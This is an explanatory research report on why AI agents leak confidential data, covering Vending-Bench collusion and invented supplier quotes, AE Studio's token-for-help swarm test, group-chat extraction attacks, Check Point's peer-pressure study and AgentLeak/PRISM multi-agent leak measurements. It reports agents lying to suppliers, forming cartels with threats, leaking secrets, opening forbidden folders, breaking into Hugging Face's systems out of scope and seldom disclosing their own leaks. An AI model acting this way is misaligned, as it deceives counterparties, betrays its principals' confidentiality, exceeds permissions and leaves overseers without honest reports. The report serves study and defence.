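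Such agreements are fragile because each agent can profit by undercutting the others. At $2.15, a bottle that costs $1.50 earns 65 cents. If three machines share the customers equally, an agent that drops its price to $2.14 earns one cent less per bottle but can nearly triple its profit by taking everyone's sales. If GPT-5.6 Sol quoted the $1.50 in its proposal to fix prices, it also leaked its supplier price to two competitors.

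Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It broke 11 agreements with competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Like Fable 5, it tried to become a supplier to its rivals. It offered them wholesale discounts if they kept to retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused. It also made up cheaper offers when negotiating with its own suppliers.

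### Supplier prices that never existed

By September collusion had disappeared, at least among the newest models. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no collusion in four Arena games between Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7. Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times. All three models deceived suppliers, however, often by making claims about what another supplier charged.

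Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. The same test would determine whether Opus 4.6 lied when it denied misdirecting its competitors.

In one single-player run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a second supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get. The second supplier matched the false price. Grok 4.7 also presented a price it had requested as one it was being charged. It asked a wholesaler whose real price was $2.55 to match $2.45, and two steps later told another supplier that the wholesaler was charging $2.45.

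On another occasion, Opus 5.5 sent a new supplier a long list of prices that it said a previous distributor had charged for months. It had bought from that distributor for about three weeks, and each price on the list was 78% to 80% of what it had really paid. Because Opus 5.5 reduced every price by almost the same proportion, the false list still showed which products were cheap and which were expensive. A supplier that guessed the proportion could use the 95 cents listed for a can of Coca-Cola to work out that the real price was between $1.19 and $1.22.

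Andon Labs says that the competing prices GPT-5.5 cited were real, so GPT-5.5 was honest about them, but it also told one supplier what another charged. An agent that invents a quote protects the true price but misleads the supplier. An agent can easily avoid both problems by asking for a lower price without citing anyone else's, which Andon Labs regards as normal negotiation. Agents also don't need to lie to do well, since GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest single-player score, never lied.

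The examples from Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 show how these models treat suppliers, but they come from single-player runs with no competitors to write to. Grok 4.7 also lied to rivals in the Arena, but an agent's willingness to deceive a wholesaler is weak evidence about whether it would tell a competitor the wholesaler's real price.

### Single-player scores and Arena scores

Press reports have confused the two versions of the test. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes the July contest between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, but reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, at $11,182, which is its single-player score. In the Arena, according to TechFeed, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200. A reader of the Vending Times article would wrongly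 conclude that Opus 5, the agent in the most cartels, had won the Arena.

| Model | Single-player balance | Arena balance | Arena round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | September 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | September 2026 |

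All five models earned less in the Arena than in the single-player version, as expected when customers can buy from a competing machine. Opus 5's balance fell the most from its single-player result, by about 37%, and Opus 5.5's fell the least, by about 12%. These results don't show that Opus 5.5's refusal to collude explains its smaller loss, because the two models faced different opponents and the averages come from very few games. The $164 difference between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 in the Arena is almost certainly meaningless.

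The ranking also changes between the two versions, with Opus 5 beating GPT-5.6 Sol when each played alone but finishing behind it when they competed. Finding a cheap supplier helps in both versions, but in the Arena an agent can lose that advantage by telling its rivals about the supplier.

### Did the agents stop oversharing?

Andon Labs published its post on Opus 4.6, the agent that hid its suppliers, in the same month as the team round in which Claude agents shared theirs. The dates therefore don't support the idea that agents gave their prices away in February and had learned to exploit them by the summer.

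The rules are a more likely reason for the difference. In the team round, Andon Labs asked agents to cooperate and gave each of them an unknown ally, whereas in ordinary rounds every agent played for itself. An agent with the same disposition in both could share information when the task calls for it and conceal it when that helps the agent. The models, the opponents and the number of runs also differed, so comparing the team round with a later one can't show whether agents in general have become more careful.

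Comparisons within a round are more reliable because the agents face the same rules and market. When Fable 5 proposed price agreements, Opus 4.8 accepted and GPT-5.5 refused, and the difference very probably lay in the models. But refusing to collude doesn't show that an agent will keep supplier information secret. Opus 5.5 turned down collusion about thirty times, and it might still name its cheapest supplier to a friendly competitor that asked where it buys its crisps.

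The models also recognized the setting as a simulation. The researchers acknowledge this, according to Inc. Russia, and regard the results as individual observations that can't support a confident ranking of the models. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doesn't think this recognition is a reason to dismiss the results. He argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models can. An agent that treats the task as a game may guard its supplier information to win, or give it away because no real company will suffer.

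To find out whether oversharing has declined, Andon Labs would have to run the same models against the same opponents in both kinds of round and count how often each one tells a rival a true supplier price or a supplier's name. These leaks are harder to count than cartels because a true price in a polite email looks like ordinary correspondence. An agent that fixes prices often admits it in its reasoning, and the prices on the machines move together afterwards.

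## Why agents tell outsiders what they were asked to keep secret

In November 2025 Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the Indian software company Zoho, received an email from a start-up founder who hoped Zoho would buy the start-up. The email named another bidder and the price it had offered. A second email followed from the founder's "browser AI agent", which apologised for disclosing confidential information and said "it was my fault as the AI agent". Deccan Herald took the story from Vembu's post on X, so it rests on his account.

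Some readers of the post doubted that an AI was responsible. They suspected that the founder was saving face or that the whole exchange was a bluff. Such a bluff would have been clever, because a buyer is more likely to believe in a rival bid that it seems to have learned about by accident. If the founder wanted Vembu to see the bid, the email was a negotiating tactic rather than a leak.

If an agent did write the first email, a habit of answering questions can't explain why it mentioned the other bidder, because the email was a cold pitch and nobody had asked it anything. Mentioning a rival bid makes a pitch more persuasive, so the agent may have disclosed it because that helped with the task.

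### How a request turns into a leak

Calling an agent cooperative describes its tendency to overshare without explaining it. Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent is looking for drawer runners and has been told to keep supplier prices confidential. A competitor's agent offers to name a good source of runners and asks what the furniture maker pays for hinges. The purchasing agent could answer "€4.20, from Brandt" for several reasons.

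One reason is how developers train models. After a model has learned to continue text, developers adjust it using ratings of its answers, and raters tend to prefer answers that deal fully with the question. During this training, the person asking is nearly always the person the model should serve, so a full answer rarely harms that person. The competitor's email reaches the purchasing agent in much the same form, as text with a question at the end, so the agent may answer it just as fully.

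This explanation is plausible but lacks direct evidence, because none of the experiments described below varied a model's training. *SwarmLeak* (Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models favoured agreeing with a user's beliefs over telling the truth. In its own tests, the share of conversations that ended in a leak ranged from 0% to 99.4% depending on the model. How developers build a model must therefore matter a great deal, but the tested models also differed in size and design, so these results don't isolate the effect of training. A direct test would give the same inbox to copies of one model from several stages of its training.

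The agent also still needs drawer runners to finish its job. The competitor is offering a way to get them, and keeping quiet about hinges doesn't help the agent do that.

To see the harm in answering, the agent has to work out that the sender competes with its principal. The email may not mention this, and most of what the agent knows about the sender may come from the sender. Even an agent that recognises a competitor may not consider how the competitor could use the price.

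The competitor has also offered something in return. People often repay favours, and a model trained on human writing may have learned to do the same. However, an agent that reveals a secret to get a supplier's name might just be trading for something it needs rather than returning a favour.

Unless someone has added software that checks outgoing messages, only one line in the agent's instructions protects supplier prices. The model processes "keep supplier prices confidential" in the same way as "find a supplier by Friday", and it has to balance the two each time it writes a message.

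### A secret in exchange for help

TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* describes a test of such an exchange by the American company AE Studio. Nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service. Each held a token, a string of characters that works like a password, and was explicitly told that it was secret and not to share it. The agents could also access a forum with 24 other agents. The forum contained the solution, but to get it, an agent first had to hand over its token and run a setup script.

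In 181 trials with the group of agents on the forum, which AE Studio called a swarm, the coding agents leaked the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. On ordinary forums, the figures were 2% and 0%. This suggests that an offer of help from a crowd of other agents can lead agents to disobey a plain instruction. But if the ordinary forums never asked for the token, part of the gap exists simply because agents give away more secrets when asked.

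ETV Bharat's *AI Agents Security Risk* (2026) reproduces an X post with results from another 49 runs, in which the agents found only leftover notes. Most of them opened the forum and 59% signed up, but only three (6%) posted the token. This is weak evidence that active agents are more persuasive than old messages, because with so few leaks the true rate could easily be as high as 15%, the same as with the swarm.

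AE Studio also told some agents that this was their final attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed. Of these agents, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of the others. This is fairly good evidence that pressure to finish makes an agent less careful, although the test involved running untrusted code rather than revealing a secret.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request from the swarm in 50 trials, though its true leak rate could still be as high as about 6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for much of the leaked material. If the 50 GPT-6.1-Sol trials were among the 181, the other models leaked the token about 21% of the time.

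Price alone doesn't explain this well, although TechRadar presents it as a difference between cheap and expensive models. GLM-5.3 costs $1.40 per million input tokens and GPT-6.1-Sol costs $2. AE Studio's chief scientist, Diogo de Lucena, instead blames open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and says they will always be harder to control. But all five models that Farajidizaji and colleagues tested were open-weight, and two almost never leaked anything.

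The agents rarely disclosed what they had done unless asked. Of the 43 that gave away the token, 8 told their users unprompted, and all 43 admitted it when asked directly. (These 43 must include runs outside the 181 trials, since 15% of 181 is only about 27.) Of 117 script runs, agents disclosed 15 unprompted and admitted 109 when asked. A manager could therefore discover many leaks by routinely asking a purchasing agent whether it has sent a supplier's price to anyone, but only after the price has been shared.

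These figures make the apology to Vembu look slightly odd. Fewer than one in five of AE Studio's agents reported a leak even to their own users, yet the start-up's agent supposedly apologised to the outsider who had received the information. This is only weak support for the sceptics, because the start-up's agent was an earlier one doing a different job, and the founder may have told it to apologise.

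### Colleagues who ask for a record

In AE Studio's experiment, the agent received something in exchange for its secret. Farajidizaji and colleagues tested whether agents would also give secrets away during ordinary work conversation, and whether several people asking together would learn more than one person asking alone.

The researchers wrote 24 group-chat scenarios set in healthcare, law, finance and software engineering. In each, the target agent has a job, such as helping to sort out a failed hospital referral, and can look up one confidential record with a private tool. Its instructions let it discuss the work but forbid it to post any of five protected fields: a first name, a surname, a date of birth and two details specific to the case, such as a medical record number. The attackers pose as colleagues and try to get the agent to post the protected fields. They may not invent emergencies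 or claim authority that their roles don't give them.

GLM 5.2 played the attackers, alone in one condition and as a swarm of four in the other. The four could plan in a chat hidden from the target, and another copy of GLM 5.2 chose which of them would speak next. Each of the five target models faced every scenario with each of seven conversational strategies, for a total of 168 runs per target in each condition. In both conditions, a run ended at the first disclosure or when it reached 200,000 tokens, including those the swarm used for planning.

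The researchers counted a leak if the target posted at least one protected field. They separately recorded whether the target had used its tool to look up any protected field, which its instructions allowed.

| Target model | Leaked to one attacker | Leaked to four attackers | Looked up protected data (one attacker) | Looked up protected data (four attackers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 99.4% | 98.2% | 100% | 99.4% |
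| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 95.2% | 100% | 96.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58.9% | 44.6% | 95.2% | 79.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.6% | 0% | 64.3% | 46.4% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0% | 0% | 9.5% | 10.1% |

A single attacker did at least as well as four coordinating attackers against every model. It also got more information from the first leak. Nemotron's first leak revealed an average of 85.4% of the protected fields to a single attacker (counting the one run without a leak as zero), compared with 68.1% to a group of four.

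This result depends on the four attackers sharing one token budget. An attacker uses tokens to reread the conversation every time it takes a turn, and the swarm uses more tokens on private planning, which the single attacker can use to ask questions. So the experiment shows that four attackers do no better than one with the same total number of tokens. Four might do better if each had a full budget, and a competitor that wants a price may not care much about the cost of the extra tokens.

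The single attacker was also the team leader in half of the scenarios. In the swarm, only one of the four attackers held that position, so some of the single attacker's success may have come from its rank.

Leakage depended much more on the target model than on the number of attackers, and model size doesn't explain the difference between models. GPT-OSS, with 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), leaked to a single attacker in more than half of its runs, while Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion, never leaked. But Muse Glimmer looked up protected data in only about 33 of its 336 runs, so it had nothing to reveal in the others. GLM 5.2 is a better example of restraint, since it looked up the data in about 108 of its runs with a single attacker and disclosed one field in one of them.

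Even that rate becomes a problem if the attacker can keep trying. If each new conversation has a 1-in-168 chance of leaking the secret and the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one leak after *n* conversations is 1 − (167/168)ⁿ, which passes 50% at 117 conversations. A purchasing agent with many correspondents might have that many in a few months, though few would be with someone determined to extract a secret.

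The experiment gives the clearest evidence that a model treats secrecy as one instruction among several. The agents had an explicit secrecy rule that covered everyone in the chat, and four of the five models broke it at least once. In one conversation, Nemotron fetched the record and twice replied without revealing any of it, then gave away every protected field in its next message, although the rule had not changed. The wording of an instruction doesn't determine how much weight a model gives it, since GLM 5.2 almost always obeyed a rule that Nemotron almost always broke.

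### Did the attackers' tactics matter?

Comparing the seven strategies gives a rough test of the other explanations, but only for GPT-OSS, because Nemotron and Qwen leaked under nearly any strategy and the other two models under almost none. With a single attacker, GPT-OSS leaked in 58.3% of runs when the attacker offered to exchange information, close to its average of 58.9%. It leaked slightly less often, in 50% of runs, when the attacker stressed that the work was urgent. So neither offering to reciprocate nor stressing urgency seems to add much to simply asking for the record during shared work.

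The most successful strategy was to ask the target for advice and steer the conversation until posting the record became the obvious next step. It worked in 83.3% of runs and produced GLM 5.2's only leak. This would fit the explanation based on training, because the agent reveals the secret while giving helpful advice. But each figure comes from just 24 runs, and when a swarm used the same strategy against GPT-OSS, it worked in only 45.8% of runs.

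Longer conversations give an agent more opportunities to reveal a secret. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated a month on a social network with thousands of agents and found more privacy violations in conversations with several turns than in single messages. One possible reason is growing familiarity. Another is that an attacker who gets a refusal can try again with a better request. One of the studies that Farajidizaji and colleagues cite attributes much of the advantage of longer attacks to these retries. Buyers and suppliers often write to each other for years, so a purchasing agent would be exposed to both familiarity and repeated requests.

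### Teammates who argue and teammates who change their minds

Pressure can also make an agent more careful. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, by Laurmaa, describes an experiment by the security company Check Point, Laurmaa's employer. An agent on a finance team had to complete a report that required a file from a folder it had been told not to open. To obey, it had to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it read a shared board with updates from ten teammates. Check Point had written these updates in advance, so the company could repeat each condition hundreds of times and change only one thing between conditions.

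The agent opened the folder in 33% of runs when nobody encouraged it to break the rule, and less often when teammates did. The rate was 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, 9% when they argued that a quick look would do less damage than three blocked tickets, and 17% when a teammate that had helped the agent earlier asked it to return the favour.

This is the strongest evidence against reciprocity as a cause of leaks. It need not contradict AE Studio's results, because the two situations differ. Check Point's teammate appealed to a favour it had already done, whereas AE Studio's forum offered a solution that the agent could get only by giving up its token. An agent could ignore past favours and still trade a secret for something it needs. If so, the unfinished task contributed more to the leaks on the forum than any urge to repay help.

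The agent's behaviour when left alone also supports the explanation based on task pressure. It broke an explicit rule in 33% of runs because the report required it, although it could have reported the problem and stopped. That rate doesn't measure how often agents break rules in general, because Check Point had adjusted the scenario so that the agent would be close to undecided.

The agent broke the rule more often after seeing teammates change their behaviour. In these runs, the teammates first agreed to respect the rule, then posted that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and asked the agent for nothing. One such reversal raised the rate of rule-breaking from 33% to 48%. In the main series, which had its own baseline, the agent opened the folder in 44% of runs with no reversals, 74% with four and 98% with eight. Laurmaa suggests that a reversal looks like a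 sign of new information, whereas a teammate that argues for breaking the rule from the start is easier to recognise as pressure.

The agent never mentioned its teammates as a reason in more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, and about 90% of the time it gave no explanation. AE Studio's agents usually told the truth about what they had done when asked, but Check Point's results suggest that an agent's own log may be a poor guide to why it acted.

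Check Point sells software that blocks forbidden actions by agents, so it benefits when companies worry about such actions. Its finding that direct persuasion backfired is easier to believe because it doesn't obviously help Check Point sell anything. The larger limitation is that the agent opened a folder but told nobody what was in it. Agents often look up protected data without disclosing it, as the tests with patient records showed.

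A real incident also suggests that peers' misconduct can influence agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used a makeshift message board to coordinate, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the strength of this influence is unclear, because agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Their peers may have given them an excuse for something they were inclined to do anyway.

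The same effect may appear weakly in the group chats. Swarms did worse than single attackers under most strategies, but they came closest, or did slightly better, when they offered to share their own records first. This was true for all three models that leaked often, measured by how much of the record each model revealed. Several colleagues posting their own details may have made sharing look normal. With 24 runs per strategy, the pattern could also be chance.

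A purchasing agent would face this kind of influence in a group chat where other buyers' agents have started posting what they pay, even if no one asked for its prices. If Check Point's result carries over from opening files to sending messages, such a chat would be riskier than a competitor who asks directly and argues when the agent refuses.

### Whether the agent understands whom it is writing to

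The remaining explanation is that agents judge recipients badly. This is plausible for the Arena's team round, where Claude agents sent supplier prices to rivals they may have mistaken for teammates. The experiments with tokens and patient records provide less evidence about it, because their rules forbade the agent to share the secret with anyone, so it didn't have to distinguish friends from competitors to obey. Agents still leaked in those tests, so they can fail even when the recipient's identity makes no difference.

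In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of live agents that had email and accounts on the chat service Discord. Owners and outsiders could both write to the agents, so the agents had to keep track of whose requests they should answer. The researchers tried impersonation and other kinds of manipulation. According to Northeastern University's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test*, the researchers could easily get the agents to reveal information by appealing to guilt.

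However, an agent that yields to guilt may still know that it is talking to a stranger. The researchers were also looking for failures and chose their methods as they went, so the study is better evidence that such leaks can happen than of how often or why they do. By contrast, GPT-4.1's good results with outside recipients in the office tests suggest that a model can take account of the recipient when the task makes clear who that is.

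As with the team round, isolating this cause would mean keeping the request the same and changing only what the agent knows about the sender. (The section on trust calibration describes experiments that vary trust in this way.)

### From tokens and patient records to prices

A secret token is easy to protect in principle. No message to an outsider ever needs to include it, so the rule "never share it" covers every case, and researchers can detect a leak by searching for the exact string. A patient's name is a little harder to protect because a hospital sometimes has to share it, but the group-chat tests removed that difficulty by forbidding agents to share it at all.

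A purchasing agent often has to use the price it is protecting. Suppose a new supplier offers the furniture maker hinges at €4.40, and the agent declines because the furniture maker already pays Brandt €4.20. The supplier comes down to €4.15 and the agent accepts. The agent never mentioned Brandt or €4.20, but a supplier who assumes the agent would take any better offer can work out that the old price was between €4.15 and €4.40. A test that searched the messages for "4.20" would find no leak. An agent that ignored the old price would reveal nothing about it, but might have paid €4.40.

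This makes it hard to say whether prices would leak more or less often than the secrets in these tests. Some of the measured rates are probably too high for ordinary trade, because the attackers kept asking until they ran out of tokens, whereas a competitor's agent might ask once or not at all. In other ways the tests were easy for the agents, which had explicit rules about clearly labelled secrets. Developers also have good reason to train models to protect passwords and medical records. A hinge price looks like any other number in an email, and a buyer may legitimately quote one supplier's price to another, so an agent has seen many examples in which revealing a price was right.

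The differences between models may not carry over from one task to another either. GLM 5.2 gave away one field in 168 runs when colleagues asked for a record, yet its successor GLM-5.3 was among the models that most often gave away tokens in return for help. The newer version may be less careful, but the tasks also differed. A company that chose a model because it protects patient data could find that the same model leaks secrets when it negotiates.

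A test with supplier prices would need a bargaining task in which the agent can't do well without using what it knows. The MAGPIE benchmark, whose tasks require agents with private facts to reach an agreement, is closer to this than a chat in which the agent can safely say nothing. Researchers could give a buyer's agent its current price, let it negotiate with a new supplier, and ask the supplier's agent to estimate that price before and after the conversation. They could then weigh any gain in the estimate's accuracy against the deal the buyer got. This would distinguish an agent that saves its principal ten cents a hinge while letting the supplier's estimate get five cents closer to the true price from one that announces the price in its first email.

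## Leaks inside a company's own team of agents: AgentLeak and later tests

An agent can only reveal a price that has reached its context window. In a company with several agents, the price often gets there through another agent. Suppose the furniture maker runs a team of three. The coordinator, which divides up the work, has to prepare the autumn catalogue. It looks up the costs, including Brandt's €4.20 hinges, and asks a second agent to write the product descriptions. The writer needs only the materials and dimensions, but the coordinator has no instruction to select those, so it passes on everything it has.

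The writer sends back the descriptions with a note explaining why one wardrobe now costs more ("hinges now €4.20 from Brandt"), and the software saves the note in the team's shared memory. Three weeks later, a shop asks about the wardrobe's price. The agent that answers customers searches the memory for "wardrobe", finds the note and repeats it in its reply. The shop also stocks a competitor's wardrobes. Nobody attacked the team, and the agent that leaked the price never opened the contract with Brandt.

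### What AgentLeak measured

In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) describe a similar pattern in healthcare. A scheduling agent wrote a harmless appointment confirmation, but its message to another agent contained the patient's complete medical record. To find out how common this is, they built 1,000 scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work such as audits and mergers.

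Each scenario has a task and a set of sensitive facts, typically 29, of which the task requires about three. Two experts in the field rated every fact, and a fact counted as necessary only if both thought the task definitely or probably required it. If any other sensitive fact appeared in a channel, the run counted as a leak in that channel.

AgentLeak covers seven channels: the final output, messages between agents, data sent to tools, data that tools return, shared memory, logs and saved files. The full-scale results cover only final outputs, messages and memory. Software searched these for planted markers and for patterns such as credit card numbers, and a language model then looked for paraphrases. Of the 226 leaks the researchers sorted by type, 184 were paraphrases, such as saying an account balance "exceeds $50,000" without giving the figure. An expert reviewed 100 of the detected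 leaks and agreed with 94.

Five models attempted every scenario, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker. After the researchers excluded runs that failed or timed out, 4,979 pairs of runs remained. Single agents leaked in 43.2% of their final outputs, and two-agent teams in 27.2%. But the teams also leaked in their messages in 68.8% of runs and in shared memory in 46.7%. Across all three channels, 68.9% of team runs leaked something.

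| Model | Final output leaked | Messages leaked | Leaking runs that an output audit misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 61% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 45% |

### What an audit of outputs misses

A company that checks only final outputs would have approved 41.7% of the runs even though they leaked internally. El Yagoubi and colleagues say such checks miss 41.7% of violations, but this understates the problem because 41.7% is a share of all runs, including those with no leak. Checking only final outputs misses about 60% of the runs that leaked (41.7 out of 68.9).

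The last column of the table gives this share for each model. Auditing only the outputs is most misleading for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that does best on such an audit. It looks about 14 times safer than Mistral Large in the outputs, but only about 3.4 times safer in the messages.

In corporate tasks, the closest to purchasing, the final output leaked in 29.3% of runs and another 24.6% leaked only internally, so an audit of the output alone misses about 46% of the leaking runs. In healthcare tasks, it misses about 72%.

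A company that could audit only one channel should choose the messages. Almost every run that leaked at all did so in the messages, and no run leaked only in memory. Memory still matters because it can preserve a price long after the task has ended.

Instructions and filters also worked better on outputs than on messages. In a smaller test without attacks, telling the agents to protect privacy reduced leaks in outputs from 48% to 19%, but leaks in internal channels fell only from 31% to 29%. A filter on the final output cut leaks there to 1% but had no effect on leaks in internal channels, because it wasn't applied to them.

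### How much to read into the rates

The agents overshared during ordinary work, and attacks made little difference. Half of the scenarios included an attack, such as a malicious document or a compromised tool. Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack, 70.6% with a weak one and 66.3% with a strong one.

Attacks don't explain why messages leaked more often in the main experiment than in smaller tests of four frameworks (the software that connects agents into a team), where they leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the attacks, but the main experiment's runs without attacks leaked just as often as those with them. The difference may instead come from how the researchers set up the two experiments. The 68.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often any particular company's agents would leak.

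The scoring is also strict, since an agent allowed to share three of 29 sensitive facts fails if it leaks just one of the other 26. All five models date from 2024. Newer models may handle messages between agents more carefully, but good behaviour towards customers isn't evidence that they do, as GPT-4o's results show.

### Who is connected to whom

AgentLeak's teams had only two agents, so they can't show what happens when a secret could reach several agents. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran each of 485 AgentLeak scenarios with six different teams. The teams were the original pair; a coordinator with six workers; fully connected groups of four, seven and ten agents; and a seven-agent hierarchy with one head, two deputies and four workers. In each scenario, the researchers tracked one forbidden fact, which none of the added agents had permission to see.

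The share of scenarios with a leak somewhere stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% in every team. The arrangement mainly affected who received the secret. Without an attack, the secret reached at least one added agent in 35.3% of runs with the coordinator and six workers, 44.1% with seven fully connected agents and 49.9% with the hierarchy. The pair scores zero by definition because it has no added agents, so comparing the three seven-agent teams is more informative than describing a rise from 0%, as Ogundoyin and Ikram do.

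Group size made little difference. Fully connected groups of four, seven and ten agents exposed the secret to an added agent in 45.6%, 44.1% and 44.7% of runs. A larger group has more agents that could receive the secret, but these figures count only the runs in which at least one did, not how many agents received it in each run.

The results above all come from one model, Qwen3-32B. With GPT-5-mini, the secret reached an added agent in 57% to 66% of runs, depending on the arrangement. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the range was 9% to 12%. The hierarchy was clearly the worst arrangement only for Qwen. A company therefore can't rely on a general ranking to choose a safe arrangement, and changing the model could affect leakage more than rearranging the team.

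How often agents leak a secret also depends on its type. In the hierarchy, agents running on Gemini forwarded structured facts such as salaries, account balances and phone numbers at most 3.7% of the time, but confidential strategy 27.6% of the time and internal notes 36.4%. A hinge price on its own looks more like a salary, but a rival or a supplier could use a note saying that the furniture maker wants to leave Brandt by spring just as well as the price, and that note looks more like strategy.

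### Messages and shared records

The framework also affects how often agents disclose secrets. With the same model and scenarios, unauthorised disclosure ranged from 43.4% in AutoGen, a framework in which agents pass messages, to 0.3% in Google's ADK. Some of that difference may come from copying errors, which keep the correct price secret but also make the agents less useful. Where the researchers could check the values, AutoGen's agents reproduced them correctly 87% of the time and the ADK's only 47%.

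Ogundoyin and Ikram compared AutoGen more closely with LangGraph, a framework that keeps a shared record for later agents to read. They grouped runs of the seven-agent hierarchy by the number of steps between the agent that first held the secret and the nearest added agent. In AutoGen, an added agent received the secret in 34.0% of runs when the nearest was one step away, but in only 2.8% when the nearest was two or more steps away. In LangGraph, the figures were 55.9% and 60.3%.

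The likely reason is that an AutoGen agent in the middle has to repeat the secret before the next one can see it, and often it doesn't. In LangGraph the secret stays in the shared record, so no agent has to repeat it. The frameworks also differ in how they schedule agents and manage their work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the record. But it suggests that the furniture maker should check what each agent can read, as well as which agents send messages to each other.

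Most turns carried little risk, but when a turn asked for confirmation, an agent disclosed the secret 25.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% for handovers, explanations and other kinds of turn. A message such as "Just to confirm, is the hinge still €4.20?" reveals the price to everyone who can read it, even if the answer is no.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also checked whether two agents could work out a secret by combining what each had seen, and found no confirmed case in 172,949 pairs. This result is less reassuring for prices than for the personal data that make up much of the test, because the price of a hinge can be worked out from an order and its invoice, while a phone number can't be calculated from two harmless messages.

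### Secrets repeated along a pipeline

In a pipeline, each agent continues the work of the one before, so a secret can reappear at many points. *PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested a pipeline of a planner, a researcher, a coder and an executor that wrote the final answer. Every agent added its output to a record that all later agents read. The secrets were passwords and access keys in a simulated company's files, and a task counted as a leak if the final answer contained one.

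Without any defence, the agents leaked information in 71.2% of the 2,000 tasks. As in AgentLeak, pressure made little difference. The rate was 70.4% when requests were mostly innocent and 73.5% when they were open attempts to get secrets. The agents ran on small, older models, so agents on better models might leak less.

In a smaller set of tasks, the researchers traced where the secrets came from. The researcher agent was the first to retrieve one in 14 tasks and the coder in 6. The executor was never the first, yet 289 copies of secrets reached it in messages from other agents. In the furniture maker's team, the agent that answers customers is in the same position. Blocking its access to the contract database wouldn't help if other agents keep sending it what they found there. (The section on access control deals with permissions between agents, and the one on information minimisation with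 cleaning messages according to who will receive them.)

### Ten agents and a 5% chance

The risk of a leak grows with the number of agents, as it does with repeated attempts on a single agent, and Tapwal and colleagues give a formula for it. If ten agents can each read Brandt's price and each independently repeats it with probability 0.05, the chance that none repeats it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance that at least one repeats it is therefore about 40%, even though tests of any single agent would show a leak only 5% of the time.

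The assumption of independence is weak because agents in one team often run on the same model and read the same record. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models tend to share vulnerabilities to the same inputs. In the extreme case, all ten agents treat the price identically, so either all of them repeat it or none does. The chance that any agent repeats it is then only 5%, but a leak produces ten copies.

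A less extreme case is probably more realistic. Suppose the price seems relevant in one task out of ten. In that task each agent repeats it with probability 0.5, and in the other nine no agent does. Each agent still repeats it 5% of the time overall, but the chance of at least one repetition in a randomly chosen task is now about 10%. In all three cases the team averages half a repetition per task (ten agents times 0.05). The cases differ in whether the repetitions are spread over many tasks or concentrated in a few.

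Tapwal and colleagues argue that the calculation that treats agents as independent is cautious, because an agent that sees a secret repeated may be more likely to repeat it too. That is plausible, but it would only make further copies more likely. It can't raise the chance of at least one repetition, because the first has already happened. For the same average of 5% per agent, that chance can exceed 40% only if agents tend to repeat the secret in different tasks, and it can never exceed 50%.

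The formula also assumes that every agent can read the secret from the start. In a chain where each agent sees only the previous agent's message, the secret reaches the end only if every agent in between passes it on. If each does so with probability 0.7, the secret gets through three handovers about 34% of the time, and less often in a longer chain. AutoGen's sharp drop after one step fits this pattern better than the formula.

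Tapwal and colleagues report that leaks became more common as they lengthened their pipeline from one agent to four, but they give no figures. A company can estimate its own risk better by running the whole team of agents many times than by testing one agent and multiplying the result.

### Detecting a secret while the model writes it

The defence that Tapwal and colleagues propose is also called PRISM. A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. In ordinary prose, it usually spreads the probability over several plausible tokens, but when it copies a password, it puts nearly all the probability on the correct one. Entropy measures this spread, so it drops during copying. On a scale from 0 to 1, entropy averaged 0.094 in outputs that leaked a secret and 0.183 in clean ones.

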